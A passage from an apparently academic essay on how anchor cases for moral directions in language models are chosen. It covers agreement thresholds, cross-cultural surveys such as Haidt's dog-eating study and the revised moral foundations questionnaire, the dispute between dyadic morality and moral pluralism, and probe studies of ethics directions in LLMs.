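Even an exact count would use a strict standard of harm, because the annotators were asked whether an action "directly" caused death or pain. In one scenario, a lifeguard at a crowded beach leaves to join friends in the water. The scenario mentions no injury, so a strict coder would mark only duty, but most readers will think of someone drowning. By Gert's own definition, the lifeguard might break one of the first five rules, which also forbid significantly raising the probability of harm. Scherrer and colleagues also removed clauses that spelled out an action's consequences,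 so coders must infer more of the harm.

All three lists contain more than cruelty and killing, which counts against the worry that uncontroversial cases must be cases of harm. Four of the ten fixed points concern fairness, if gratitude and promise-keeping belong there. Gert maintains that people condemn unjustified cheating and promise-breaking as readily as hurting someone out of dislike. Annotators also found a clear right answer in scenarios where an amateur runner could take a shortcut in a marathon, or a card player could deal from the bottom of the deck. However, none of the ten fixed points or ten rules mentions purity.

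Models also did worst on the cheating scenarios. Scherrer and colleagues counted mistakes by rule only for the models that answered consistently and with confidence. Twelve of these strongly preferred the bad action in at least one scenario, choosing it at least 75% of the time. Together, the twelve did this in 41 of 888 cases (4.6%) when the scenario had the cheating label, and in 3 of 3,684 (0.1%) when it had the pain label. The models date from 2023 or earlier, several are small, and their answers are not direct evidence about a direction in their activations. But a single accuracy figure for all 687 scenarios would have hidden this difference, which is a good reason to report scores by label.

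### What an agreement threshold removes

Researchers choose anchor cases that people agree on, which may favour cases of harm. People who differ in how severely they judge acts still mostly agree about very bad ones, because even the most lenient condemn torture. If the worst acts people can think of are mostly harmful, requiring near-unanimity will keep those acts and discard milder wrongs of other kinds.

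The more agreement a researcher requires before using a case as an anchor, the larger the share of anchors that involve harm. To see the size of the effect, suppose that people's judgements of an act vary around an average with a standard deviation of 1, and that a person condemns the act if their own judgement is above zero. For 95% of people to condemn it, the average must be at least 1.64. Now take 100 harmful wrongs whose averages centre on 2 and 100 harmless wrongs whose averages centre on 1, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Requiring 95% agreement keeps about 64 harmful wrongs and 26 harmless ones, so the harmful share rises from 50% to 71%. Requiring 99% agreement keeps about 37 and 9, which raises the harmful share to 80%.

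The numbers are invented, and the argument depends on harmful wrongs being more severe on average. The history of MoralChoice doesn't show whether they are. Scherrer and colleagues began with 1,142 scenarios written by GPT-4, removed duplicates and incoherent ones, and then dropped those that annotators found ambiguous. They report that 687 remained, but not how many of the other 455 were removed for each reason or how many involved harm. Some selection also happened before annotation, because they had instructed GPT-4 to make the right choice obvious.

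Requiring agreement removes some of the cases that would be most useful for telling harm from wrongness. In *A Data-Driven Approach To Understanding Your Morality*, Over and Greenberg describe a person who cooks and eats their own dog after a car has killed it. The act hurts nobody in an obvious way, but any reasonable agreement threshold would exclude the scenario. It was among the most polarizing they tested, with answers ranging from not at all immoral to seriously immoral.

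Researchers who prefer short anchors will probably collect more injuries than betrayals, which may add to the effect. "He stabbed a stranger" needs no explanation, but a betrayal makes sense only once the reader knows who belonged to which group and what they owed it. In MoralChoice, the background to a low-ambiguity scenario averages 15 words, compared with 36 for scenarios designed to be ambiguous. This is weak evidence that clear cases need less context, because Scherrer and colleagues used different models and instructions to write the two sets.

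Asking annotators a different question could make the set less skewed towards severe acts. The MoralChoice annotators judged whether one action was clearly preferable to another, not how wrong the worse one was. Taking a shortcut in an amateur marathon is a minor offence, but it is clearly worse than staying on the route, so it can be included as an uncontroversial case.

Matching cases on wrongness is another option. Landy and Bartels (2017), in *An Empirically-Derived Taxonomy of Moral Concepts*, had 1,267 people rate 244 descriptions of behaviour and chose seven violations of each of six moral foundations. Each foundation's average wrongness rating was between 5.20 and 5.26 on a scale from 1 to 9. Matching left them with moderate wrongs, such as calling the boss an idiot in an email or criticising one's own country, and many people would not consider the second wrong at all. Matching therefore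 removes the difference in severity but doesn't produce uncontroversial cases to use as anchors.

### How the result depends on the scheme

The coding so far assumes that moral foundations theory divides morality correctly. The care foundation in that theory is the closest match for four of Gert's ten rules. Gert would add a fifth because he treats loss of freedom as a harm, while the theory can assign it to liberty.

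Landy and Bartels built a scheme by asking 372 people how likely someone who had committed one violation was to commit another. People saw violations of care, fairness, loyalty and authority, along with bad manners, as closely related, and set purity and liberty apart. Landy and Bartels labelled the large group "propriety". Eight of Gert's rules fall under propriety, and the rule about freedom falls under liberty. Deception has no clear place, and Landy and Bartels name honesty as a virtue they may have left out. An auditor who used these categories couldn't detect a harm-only list, because stabbing someone and cheating at cards would get the same code. However, the scheme describes how people predict behaviour, and people may expect the same person to commit two violations that are wrong for different reasons.

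The theory of morality as cooperation treats morality as a set of solutions to seven problems of living together, which concern family, group loyalty, reciprocity, bravery, deference, the division of resources, and property. Promises and cheating fit under reciprocity, but killing a stranger for sport has no obvious place, so an audit using this scheme might find almost no cases of harm. Behavioral Scientist's *What’s Wrong with Moral Foundations Theory*, which supports the cooperation theory, objects that the moral foundations leave out some moral domains, merge others and include purity, which it does not regard as a problem of cooperation. An auditor who accepted that objection would not see the lack of purity in the three lists as a flaw.

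At the other extreme, *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* rejects separate moral foundations and argues that people don't intuitively see any wrong as harmless. An auditor who agreed would expect harm in violations of all ten of Gert's rules, and the share of harmless anchors would be zero for any list. The yes-or-no codes would then be uninformative, but the numerical ratings in step 3 would still be useful because the rated amount of harm would vary from case to case.

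The number of rules coded as harm in one set of ten can therefore range from about zero to ten, depending on the scheme. The safest course is to publish the texts with their codes, and to code them under at least two schemes. This is practical even for long lists, since *Less Is Moral* (2026), which describes a system for detecting moral foundations in text, also computes seven cooperation scores for every text in its nine datasets. It leaves out liberty because the datasets label it inconsistently, so Gert's rule about freedom would still need coding by hand. Deception would too, because neither scheme has a separate category for it, and 244 of the MoralChoice scenarios involve it.

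## Whose agreement makes a case uncontroversial

If 95% of raters agree about a case but all the raters come from one kind of society, the case can pass as uncontroversial even though many people elsewhere would reject the verdict. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) found that researchers throughout the behavioural sciences routinely make broad claims about human psychology after studying only people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies.

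A disproportionate number of these people are American undergraduates. Neuroanthropology's *We agree it's WEIRD, but is it WEIRD enough?* (2010) highlights a second, more controversial claim in the article, that where good cross-cultural research exists, WEIRD people tend to be outliers, including in their sense of fairness and how they cooperate. If that is right, students don't represent humanity well on some of the questions that anchors cover.

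Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, agree that psychologists recruit too narrowly, but question whether the differences between societies are deep. They suggest that people in different societies may behave differently in economic games because they interpret the situation differently. Similarly, two groups that disagree about an anchor may have different values, or they may picture different acts when they read the same words.

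Moral directions have the same problem because somebody has to label the anchors. Schramowski and colleagues, for example, checked BERT's scores against the answers of students and people recruited online. The greatest danger for the harm-only hypothesis is that WEIRD raters tend to treat cases of harm as moral matters and dismiss other cases as matters of taste or custom.

### Harmless offences in three cities

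Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, looked for this tendency. They interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia, in Porto Alegre in the wealthy south of Brazil, and in Recife in the poorer northeast. In each city, they spoke to 30 adults and 30 children from a richer group and the same numbers from a poorer group. The richer adults were all university students.

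They wrote five stories meant to offend without hurting anyone:

- A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags.
- A son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, then doesn't because he is busy.
- A family eats its dog after a car has killed it.
- A brother and sister secretly kiss each other passionately on the mouth.
- A man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. (Only the adults heard this one.)

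For comparison, they added a story with an obvious victim, in which a girl pushes a boy off a swing and hurts him.

After each story, the interviewer asked whether anyone was hurt, whether seeing the act would bother the listener, and whether someone should stop or punish the person. The interviewer also described two countries, one where people do this often and one where they never do, and asked whether both customs were OK. Listeners who said one custom was bad were treating the act as wrong everywhere, not just as a breach of local convention. The table gives the percentages for adults, averaged over the five offensive stories.

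| Adults | Swing: stop or punish | Swing: wrong everywhere | Offensive stories: stop or punish | Offensive stories: wrong everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 77 | 83 | 63 | 70 |
| Recife, students | 80 | 50 | 35 | 26 |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 87 | 87 | 57 | 64 |
| Porto Alegre, students | 93 | 60 | 34 | 29 |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 100 | 87 | 63 | 63 |
| Philadelphia, students | 100 | 67 | 19 | 14 |

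Among adults, class mattered far more than nationality. Averaged over the three cities, the poorer adults were 43 percentage points more likely than the students to call the offensive acts wrong everywhere. The largest gap between any two cities, averaged over the two classes, was under 10 points. Haidt presents the study on his academic homepage as evidence that morality varied much more by class within nations than between Brazil and the United States.

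That summary fits the adults better than the children. Among the children, the class gap on the same question was 29 points, smaller than the 39-point gap between Recife and Philadelphia. In Recife, 82% of the richer children's answers treated the offensive acts as wrong everywhere, compared with 25% in Philadelphia. The study also can't isolate the effect of class, because all the richer participants in Philadelphia were white and all the poorer ones were Black, and the researchers recruited adults differently in each city. In Porto Alegre, for instance, the poorer adults were maids, gardeners and other manual workers in the students' homes.

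Different beliefs about who got hurt don't seem to explain the results. Adults named a victim other than the person acting in only 13% of cases. Haidt and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only answers in which the listener said that nobody was hurt and that the act would bother them. In Philadelphia, 60% of the poorer adults' remaining answers treated the act as wrong everywhere, compared with 10% of the students'.

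The students' moral verdicts also followed harm more closely. In the four groups that mostly tolerated the acts (the three student groups and Philadelphia's richer children), whether a person saw a victim correctly predicted 66% of judgements about whether the act was wrong everywhere, while whether the act bothered them predicted 55%. In the seven groups that mostly condemned the acts, harm predicted 56% and bother predicted 70%. A researcher who recruits only students therefore recruits the people whose moral judgements seem to follow harm most closely.

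In the flag story, none of the 30 Philadelphia students wanted anyone to stop or punish the woman, while 63% of the poorer adults in Recife did. A researcher who asked only the students could include the act in a set of anchors as uncontroversially permissible.

Recruiting the poorer adults as well wouldn't make the story an uncontroversial wrong, because none of the five offensive stories reached 90% condemnation in any adult group on either question. Among the poorer children in Recife, however, at least 97% condemned the broken promise, the eaten dog and the kiss on both questions. These three stories would pass a 95% threshold in that group but fall far below it among Philadelphia's students.

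Even a case of obvious harm can be uncontroversial or disputed within the same group, depending on what the researcher asks. Every adult interviewed in Philadelphia wanted someone to stop or punish the girl at the swing, but only 67% of the students there, and 50% of those in Recife, called her act wrong everywhere.

### The revised moral foundations questionnaire

Three cities can't show how moral concerns vary around the world. Psychologists have usually studied that variation with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people how strongly they endorse each foundation. The questionnaire has often performed poorly outside the West. In many samples, answers to questions about the same foundation don't correlate well. Iranians and Americans also respond to the items so differently that researchers can't compare their scores directly.

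Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, built a replacement questionnaire. They began with 116 statements, tested them in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, and ended with 36. They also split fairness into equality, the concern that people get the same, and proportionality, the concern that they get what they have earned. The main study covered 3,902 people in 19 other countries, about 205 in each, with samples balanced for age, gender and political orientation.

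Endorsement of purity varied most, with averages from 2.51 in Ireland to 4.19 in Egypt on a scale from 1 to 5. The average for purity was 0.19 below the average for care in Egypt and 1.50 below it in Ireland. People in countries culturally further from the United States tended to score higher on every foundation, but the correlation was stronger for purity (0.43) than for care (0.16). An anchor set with no purity cases would leave out a concern that Egyptians endorse almost as strongly as care.

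The exact size of the difference is uncertain because purity was also the hardest foundation to compare across countries. A Chilean and an Egyptian who care equally about purity may rate the statement that the body is like a temple differently if one reads it as health advice and the other as religious teaching. Atari and colleagues estimated that an item's baseline shifted between countries in this way 5.3% of the time for care, 24.6% for loyalty and 39.5% for purity. Up to 25% counts as acceptable. The statement about the body was the least consistent of the purity items.

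How the foundations clustered also varied by country. In the American data, care and equality formed one cluster, and loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality formed another, which resembles the standard division into individualizing and binding foundations. Ireland and New Zealand had the same two clusters, but in Peru equality grouped with purity, and in the other 16 countries all six foundations formed a single cluster. Researchers who sort anchors into individualizing and binding cases may therefore be using a division that is mostly American.

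The team also measured how strongly each foundation was tied to the others. Authority had the strongest ties in 14 of the 19 countries, loyalty in three, equality in Belgium and proportionality in Morocco. Care did not have the strongest ties in any country, so people's views on care are an unreliable guide to their views on the other foundations. Care can still matter greatly to people even if it varies independently of their other concerns.

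In *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory* (2019), however, Doğruyol and colleagues tested a short form of the old questionnaire in 30 societies and concluded that its five-part structure is stable across WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures. Atari and colleagues object that dividing societies into these two groups hides differences of degree.

PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) quotes the researchers acknowledging that the new study reached only people "educated enough to complete the surveys online". If class and schooling divide people as sharply as they did in Brazil and Philadelphia, its 19 national samples may understate how much people disagree.

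A bigger limitation for choosing anchors is that the questionnaire measures general commitments. People rate how well a statement such as "I believe chastity is an important virtue" describes them. Someone could rate every statement about care low and still condemn torture, and someone who values loyalty highly could still approve of a particular whistleblower.

### Agreement beyond harm in sixty societies

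The best evidence that people agree about more than harm comes from *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019), which tests the theory of morality as cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere approve of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, such as helping family and respecting property.

The researchers used anthropologists' written accounts of 60 societies, chosen to represent every major region of the world, so they didn't depend on students or internet users. From these they extracted 3,460 paragraphs about morality, and coders recorded whether each one presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. Of the 962 judgements they recorded, 961 were that the behaviour was good. The exception concerned the Chuuk of Micronesia, who, according to one account, admire open theft because it shows that the thief isn't intimidated by others. Seven other paragraphs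 about the Chuuk present respect for property as good.

The result doesn't establish that all 60 societies approve of all seven behaviours. The coders found evidence for an average of 4.4 behaviours per society, leaving about 37% of society-behaviour pairs without any. Even a passing mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted, which made approval easy to find. An independent coder often disagreed with the researchers about whether a paragraph contained relevant evidence, especially on dividing resources, where their kappa was only 0.14 before they discussed the differences. But they never disagreed about whether a behaviour was good or bad, so a more careful count would probably change the totals more than the direction of the result.

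For anchors, the main objection is that approval of a kind of act doesn't settle particular cases. The coding guide lists avenging a relative's death and giving one's family preferential treatment as ways of helping family. Plenty of people who value family would condemn a revenge killing, or a mayor who gives a contract to a cousin. The guide also counts both equal shares and shares based on effort as fair. If one of two fishermen did most of the work, the two rules would give him different shares of the catch, and the finding that everyone values fairness doesn't show which division is right.

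Curry and colleagues expect such conflicts. They predict that people will condemn a cooperative act only when it undermines a larger form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. They found 18 further passages in which two of the seven values conflicted, and in half of these the conflict was between helping family and helping the group. A researcher can use their list to choose topics for anchors, but then has to write cases in which no other value conflicts and check those cases with raters.

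Curry and colleagues' supplement cites older evidence that is closer to the kind needed for anchors. People in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia rated specific antisocial offences. Curry and colleagues report a general consensus across the six countries on how far the acts should be tolerated, how much official punishment they deserve, and how they rank. People in very different countries can evidently agree about particular acts, at least those serious enough to call for official punishment.

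This evidence doesn't cover purity, which isn't among the seven behaviours. It also doesn't show that people condemn betrayal or theft when nobody is worse off, because in ordinary life both usually harm someone.

### Raters, questionnaires and training text

Complaints that moral anchors are too Western often combine three problems, and fixing one doesn't fix the others.

Raters may drop cases that don't involve harm because they don't see those cases as moral questions. The Philadelphia students often said that an act would bother them but still treated it as a matter of convention. If a researcher discards every case that some raters call "not a moral question", raters like these can remove most of the purity cases without disputing that the acts are disgusting. It would help to recruit raters from outside universities and to record why each rater rejected a case.

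The same question may also measure different things in different countries, and adding raters won't solve that. Haidt and colleagues describe a disagreement over a custom in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar that forbids widows to eat fish. Americans saw the rule as arbitrary, but people in the town believed that fish stimulates a widow's sexual appetite, and that she would act on it and offend her dead husband's spirit. Both groups might agree that a widow shouldn't wrong her husband, and disagree only about whether eating fish does so. Researchers can detect this problem by asking raters what happened and who it affected before asking for a verdict.

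The model may have learned a narrow morality because most of its training text is in English. Perfectly chosen raters would reveal this problem but wouldn't fix it. If the training text includes few Egyptian or Peruvian discussions of right and wrong, the model's activations may contain little information about those moral views, even if the labels improve.

### Ethics directions and errors about customs

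In *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models*, Ramezani and Xu (2025) tested whether a direction built from Western moral judgements is related to a model's mistakes about other cultures. They studied six models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma families, each with and without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests and suit human preferences.

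Ramezani and Xu trained logistic regression probes to find an ethics direction in each model. They used everyday moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, written by English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. The best probe classified 82% of new scenarios correctly. They then had the models judge 1,818 short scenes about manners from 75 countries. In one, Emily brings flowers to a friend's house and presents them with both hands, which is acceptable in Lebanon. For each scene, they computed the cosine between the model's activations and its ethics direction.

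The cosine predicted many of the errors. The instruction-tuned LLaMA-2 model with 13 billion parameters was more likely to reject an acceptable custom when the scene pointed less towards "ethical" (correlation −0.55), and more likely to approve of an unacceptable one when the scene pointed more towards it (0.59). Most of the other LLaMA and Mistral models showed at least part of this pattern, but it was weak or absent in three of the four Gemma models. Instruction tuning often strengthened it. In Mistral, for example, the correlation for wrongly rejected customs went from −0.50 to −0.70.

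Acceptable customs from North America, Europe and Central Asia lay closest to the ethics direction, and those from South Asia, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa lay furthest away. Customs from high-income countries also lay closer to it than those from low-income countries.

This doesn't prove that Western ethics caused the errors. The models had to classify each act as acceptable or unacceptable, so their activations probably contained some of the approval or disapproval they were about to express. A direction that tracks general approval would then predict the answers, whether or not they were correct. When Ramezani and Xu added the direction to the activations of the 13-billion-parameter model, it rejected fewer acceptable customs but approved more unacceptable ones, as one would expect if the direction just makes approval more likely.

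The scenes also don't name the country, so an answer marked wrong may be right somewhere else. A second test avoids this problem by naming the culture in each question, such as whether Polish people smile a lot when they meet. When the same model answered incorrectly, the wrong answers it chose lay closer to the ethics direction than the correct ones, by about half a standard deviation. This supports the link between the direction and cultural errors, though the result again varied across models.

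The study also provides some evidence that the ethics direction contains more than harm. Presenting flowers with one hand hurts nobody in any obvious way, so a direction that tracked only harm would pick up little in scenes like these, yet the ethics direction still predicted the models' verdicts. However, the extra content could be politeness or general approval rather than fairness, loyalty or purity.

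Ramezani and Xu suspect that English training text is part of the cause, but they tested only in English and didn't vary the training language. Comparing moral directions from English and Chinese text would test this more directly.

### A rule for reporting agreement

An anchor set should come with a statement of who agreed, on what question, and by how much in each group, because groups can disagree even when pooled agreement is high. Suppose 95 students and 5 manual workers rate a case, and all the students condemn the act while all the workers approve of it. Pooled agreement is 95%, but the lowest figure for any group, 0% among the workers, shows the dispute.

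Country alone is too coarse a way to divide raters. The interviews in Brazil and Philadelphia show that schooling and class can matter more than country. In the 19-country study, average purity scores were 3.94 among Muslims, 3.21 among Christians and 2.45 among people with no religion. People on the left and right also disagree within a single country.

The sample from each group also has to be large enough. If all 30 people sampled from a group agree, as the Philadelphia students did about stopping the girl at the swing, up to 9.5% of the group could still disagree, at the usual 95% confidence level. To be equally confident that at least 95% of the group agrees, a researcher needs a sample of 59 people who all agree.

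The researcher should also publish the rejected cases, and say whether raters disagreed about the verdict or said the question wasn't a moral one. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a set contains mostly harm cases because people agree mostly about harm, or because raters dismissed the other cases as not moral.

A report that followed this rule might read: "In each of Brazil, Egypt and the United States, we asked 80 students and 80 adults without a degree which of two acts was worse. We kept cases with at least 95% agreement in all six groups. We dropped 40 cases, 22 of them because raters in at least one group said neither act was a moral matter. We asked nobody in East or South Asia." A reader would know not to call the anchors universal and which 22 cases to look at first.

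## Whether every moral wrong is a perceived harm

Suppose a goodness direction gives a low score to the story of the woman who cleans her bathroom with her old flag. One psychologist might conclude that the direction responds to loyalty, which would be evidence against the harm-only hypothesis. Another might count the same score as evidence for the hypothesis, because people who condemn the woman think she has injured her country. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires defining harm first.

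Pluralists, including the founders of moral foundations theory, hold that people have several distinct kinds of moral concern. Kurt Gray and colleagues hold that perceived harm underlies them all. Gray and Pratt (2024), in *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, argue that moral judgements differ between cultures and political camps but have perceived harm in common. People everywhere perceive harm in terms of intention, causation and suffering, and their culture influences where they see it.

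### How dyadic morality works

According to the theory of dyadic morality, people compare acts with a mental template of harm, in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable victim. The more closely an act fits this template, the more wrong it seems. Murder fits very closely and overspending hardly at all. The theory also holds that it takes effort to conclude that an act is harmless.

According to the theory, an act seems immoral when it combines perceived harm with a broken norm and a bad feeling. Giving a stranger a million dollars is unexpected, but nobody minds. An adult who spits in their own soup at a restaurant and then eats it breaks a norm and disgusts the other diners, but on the theory's account the act doesn't seem immoral in the way that theft does because it has no victim.

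Culture affects who counts as a victim and what counts as harm. In *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues discuss interviews that the anthropologist Richard Shweder conducted in India and Chicago. Only the Indian Brahmins condemned a son who ate chicken shortly after his father's death. They believed this could stop the father's soul from reaching the afterlife, so the case fits the template, with the soul as the victim. But the Brahmins also talked about pollution and defilement, which pluralists treat as a separate concern.

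Judging an act wrong can also lead people to see harm in it. Children whose parents tell them that an act is just wrong may come to see it as harmful, which makes it seem worse. In some experiments, people have reported victims in acts that researchers designed to be harmless. Over time, this loop could enlarge a small disagreement, as each side sees more harm in what it already condemns.

The theory also predicts which cases people will agree about. Murder and abuse threaten survival directly, so nearly everybody sees the harm. Prostitution, patriotism and taxation affect survival only indirectly, so people can disagree about whether anyone suffers. If this is right, the anchors researchers choose because raters agree on them will mostly be obvious harms, even if the raters come from every kind of society.

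### Weirdness and severity

Pluralists could point to experiments in which people judged harmful and impure acts differently. Gray and Keeney (2015) argued that these experiments compared mismatched examples. The harmful acts were usually serious and familiar, such as assault, while the impure acts were milder and much stranger, such as drinking urine.

Gray and Keeney asked two samples of 69 and 107 people to rate scenarios for severity, weirdness, harm and impurity. The purity scenarios were rated weirder and less severe than the harm scenarios. Ratings of harm and impurity were strongly correlated (0.89 and 0.87), and people rated the harm scenarios as more impure than the purity scenarios.

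A difference in how weird two acts are can be mistaken for a difference in their moral content. Earlier researchers had found that people judge impure acts more leniently than harmful ones but think worse of the person who commits them. When Gray and Keeney controlled for weirdness and severity, an act's weirdness predicted judgements of character better than its moral category did. Weirdness could also confound a moral direction. If the direction gives a low score to a man who rinses his mouth with urine, the score may reflect the strangeness of the act rather than its impurity.

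The correlations are harder to interpret. Suppose harm and impurity are separate concerns, but both ratings also rise with how bad an act seems overall. If overall badness has seven times the variance of the part unique to each rating, the two ratings will correlate at 7/8, or about 0.88, even though each partly reflects a separate concern. People who rate an assault as more impure than drinking urine may also be using "impure" to mean "very wrong". Gray and Keeney's results show that these ratings don't isolate a separate concern with purity, but not that people condemn impure acts because of the harm.

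### Nine meanings of purity

Researchers also use the word "purity" loosely. Gray and colleagues reviewed 158 papers from 1990 to 2019 that defined moral purity, and found about nine meanings.

| Meaning of purity | Share of papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding what disgusts people | 87% | Not doing something revolting |
| Avoiding germs and contamination | 82% | Not eating rotten meat |
| Chastity and sexual taboos | 78% | Not kissing a sibling passionately |
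| Keeping to the natural order | 55% | Not doing something "unnatural" |
| Respecting God | 51% | Attending church |
| Protecting the soul | 50% | Not selling one's soul |
| Self-control | 25% | Resisting one's desires |
| Not being immoral in general | 23% | Having no unethical deeds to recall |
| Avoiding immoral thoughts | 15% | Keeping one's mind clean |

The shares add up to far more than 100% because 96% of the papers combined at least two meanings. Gray and colleagues report that 76% of the papers defined purity in contrast to harm. They conclude that "purity" is a label for any moral concern that doesn't involve one person obviously hurting another, and that a collection this mixed can't be a single psychological mechanism.

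The 76% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Only 16% of the papers explicitly described impure acts as wrong but harmless. The other 60% contrasted purity with harm less directly, for instance by defining them side by side, as a paper that lists the moral foundations naturally would. Gray and colleagues, who favour the dyadic theory, also did the coding themselves, though they published all the definitions for others to check.

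Ratings by ordinary Americans are better evidence. The raters found the purity scenarios less similar to one another than the harm scenarios, and thought they fit the definition of purity less well than the harm scenarios fit the definition of harm. But they found the loyalty scenarios slightly more similar to one another than the harm scenarios, so the confusion over purity is no reason to doubt that loyalty is a coherent concern.

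Splitting purity into nine concerns doesn't make any of them a concern about harm either. Some people may care about respecting God or controlling their desires for its own sake. Kachanoff and co-authors (2023) suggest that impure acts are "abstract harms", which only some people see as indirectly causing suffering. That makes harm a very broad category too, with victims that range from bodies to souls. Defenders of the harm view can reply that all these harms involve an agent damaging a victim, whereas the nine meanings of purity share no such structure.

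### The pluralists' reply

In a response on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and Peter Ditto say that Gray's group attacks a version of moral foundations theory that its founders never proposed. In that version, each foundation is a module that detects one kind of violation and works in isolation from the rest, so an act that seemed both impure and harmful would refute the theory. They say they claimed only that evolution prepares people to moralise certain kinds of concern, which each culture then develops in its own way. One act can engage several of these concerns, so a high correlation between harm and impurity doesn't refute the theory.

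They also accuse the dyadic theorists of switching between a strong claim, that all moral concerns reduce to harm, and a weak one, that harm is the most important or most common concern but others exist independently. In their view, Gray and colleagues test the weak claim, which is uncontroversial, and then say they have confirmed the strong one. The critics also object to stretching "harm" so far that impurity becomes harm to the soul and disrespect becomes harm to authority.

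They add that even if this redefinition worked, someone would still have to explain why liberals and conservatives see harm in different places. Womick, Kubin and colleagues offer an explanation in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (2026). Across twelve studies, they found that liberals and conservatives disagree about who is especially vulnerable to mistreatment. The possible victims fell into four groups, which they call the Environment, the Othered, the Powerful and the Divine. Assumptions about vulnerability explained the link between ideology and moral judgement, usually better than the moral foundations did.

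This is progress for the dyadic side, because researchers can measure beliefs about vulnerability separately from moral verdicts. But moral verdicts could still influence those beliefs. For example, someone might regard the divine as vulnerable because they already think blasphemy is wrong.

The two sides also agree more than their polemics suggest. Haidt, Graham and Ditto accept that people judge acts by harm more often than by any other foundation, at least in the West, and that people tend to imagine a victim when none is apparent. They concede that their earlier writing sometimes made all the foundations seem equally important in everyday life. Neither side would therefore be surprised if a goodness direction depended heavily on harm.

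### Separating pain from injustice

Part of the dispute comes from the word "harmful", which often implies that the damage was unjustified. Boxers hurt each other and courts make prisoners suffer, but many people consider both acceptable. In *Which appraisals are foundational to moral judgment*, Piazza, Sousa and colleagues (2018) therefore measured harm by asking whether an act caused someone pain and whether it made someone worse off. They asked separately about injustice (whether the act was unjust, unfair, selfish or dishonest), impurity, disloyalty and disrespect for authority.

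In their first study, 155 Americans described a wrong they had recently witnessed or heard about. Injustice ratings predicted judgments of wrongness more strongly than harm ratings did, with standardised coefficients of 0.48 and 0.29. The other ratings were not significant predictors, perhaps because people rarely come across treason or incest.

To cover such cases, Piazza and colleagues wrote ten scenarios, two for each moral foundation. Two groups of Americans (206 and 251 people) and 414 Greek students rated them. The table shows how much an act's wrongness rating, on a seven-point scale, rose with each extra point on one other rating when the rest stayed the same.

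| Rating | US, asked how "wrong" | US, asked how "morally wrong" | Greece, asked how "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injustice | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Impurity | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Harm (pain and reduced well-being) | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Disrespect for authority | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.15 |
| Disloyalty | 0.02 (not significant) | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.02 (not significant) |

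Suppose two acts cause equal pain, but one seems two points more unjust. Based on the figures for the first American group, people would rate the more unjust act about 0.94 points more wrong. Two extra points of harm would add only 0.32 points. A direction that tracked only pain and loss of well-being would miss the 0.94-point difference.

The comparison is slightly biased against harm. Calling an act unjust, selfish or dishonest already criticises it, whereas "caused someone pain" is a neutral description. Piazza and colleagues took the moral judgement out of the harm questions but left it in the injustice questions, so some of the advantage of injustice may come from the wording. The word "impure" has the same problem if people use it to mean "very wrong". Piazza and colleagues measured these perceptions without manipulating them, so the coefficients don't prove that perceived injustice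 causes condemnation.

The results don't fully fit moral foundations theory either. In a summary for general readers, Piazza writes that pluralism seems correct, but that some of the five foundations contributed little or nothing of their own. Disloyalty is the clearest example. It had no detectable effect across the ten scenarios in any group, though it helped predict judgements of both loyalty scenarios in the first American group.

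Researchers also disagree about whether perceived injustice explains why acts seem wrong, as Gray says perceived harm does. In *The deflationary model of harm and moral wrongdoing*, Kürthy and Sousa argue that a harmful act seems wrong when people perceive it as unjust, citing one study that measured perceived injustice and another that manipulated it. Royzman and Borislow (2023) reply that people sometimes consider an act unjust without considering it wrong. If they are right, perceived injustice isn't enough to make an act seem wrong, just as pain isn't.

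### Intentions and amounts

Another way to test the dyadic theory is to compare harmful and impure acts that people consider equally harmful. In early experiments, people judged it much worse to poison a colleague's coffee on purpose than by accident, but only slightly worse to rinse one's mouth with urine on purpose than by accident. Pluralists took this as evidence that people judge the two kinds of act differently. However, the two acts also differ in severity, weirdness and whether they affect anyone else.

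Kupfer, Inbar and Tybur, in *Reexamining the role of intent in moral judgements of purity violations* (2020), used better-matched pairs of harm and purity violations. In one pair, a person leaving a full lift either presses the buttons for every floor or farts. Across 14 scenarios, they found no significant difference between the two kinds of violation in how much intent mattered.

Sweetman and McManus, in *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent* (2026), calculated that a study with 14 scenarios had only about a 25% chance of detecting a small difference. They added 56 similar scenarios, registered their plan in advance and analysed the judgements of 226 Americans. Intent mattered less for impure acts than for harmful ones. On a seven-point scale, participants rated a harmful act about 2.4 points more wrong when it was done on purpose, and an impure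 act about 1.9 points more wrong. The difference is small (0.27 standard deviations), but it barely changed when the researchers adjusted for weirdness.

On average, people rated the harmful and impure acts as equally harmful, so a difference in perceived harm between the two sets can't explain the gap. The harm ratings also don't reproduce the pattern. Acting on purpose raised wrongness ratings by 0.49 points more for harmful acts than for impure ones, but it raised harm ratings by only 0.15 points more. A direction that matched people's harm ratings exactly would therefore still miss part of how they judge accidents.

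Rottman and Young (2019) found a similar difference in how much the amount of wrongdoing matters. People judged a large dose of a harmful act to be clearly worse than a small one, but the dose mattered considerably less for impure acts. This is hard to explain if impurity is just another harm, unless people believe that even a little defilement causes most of the harm.

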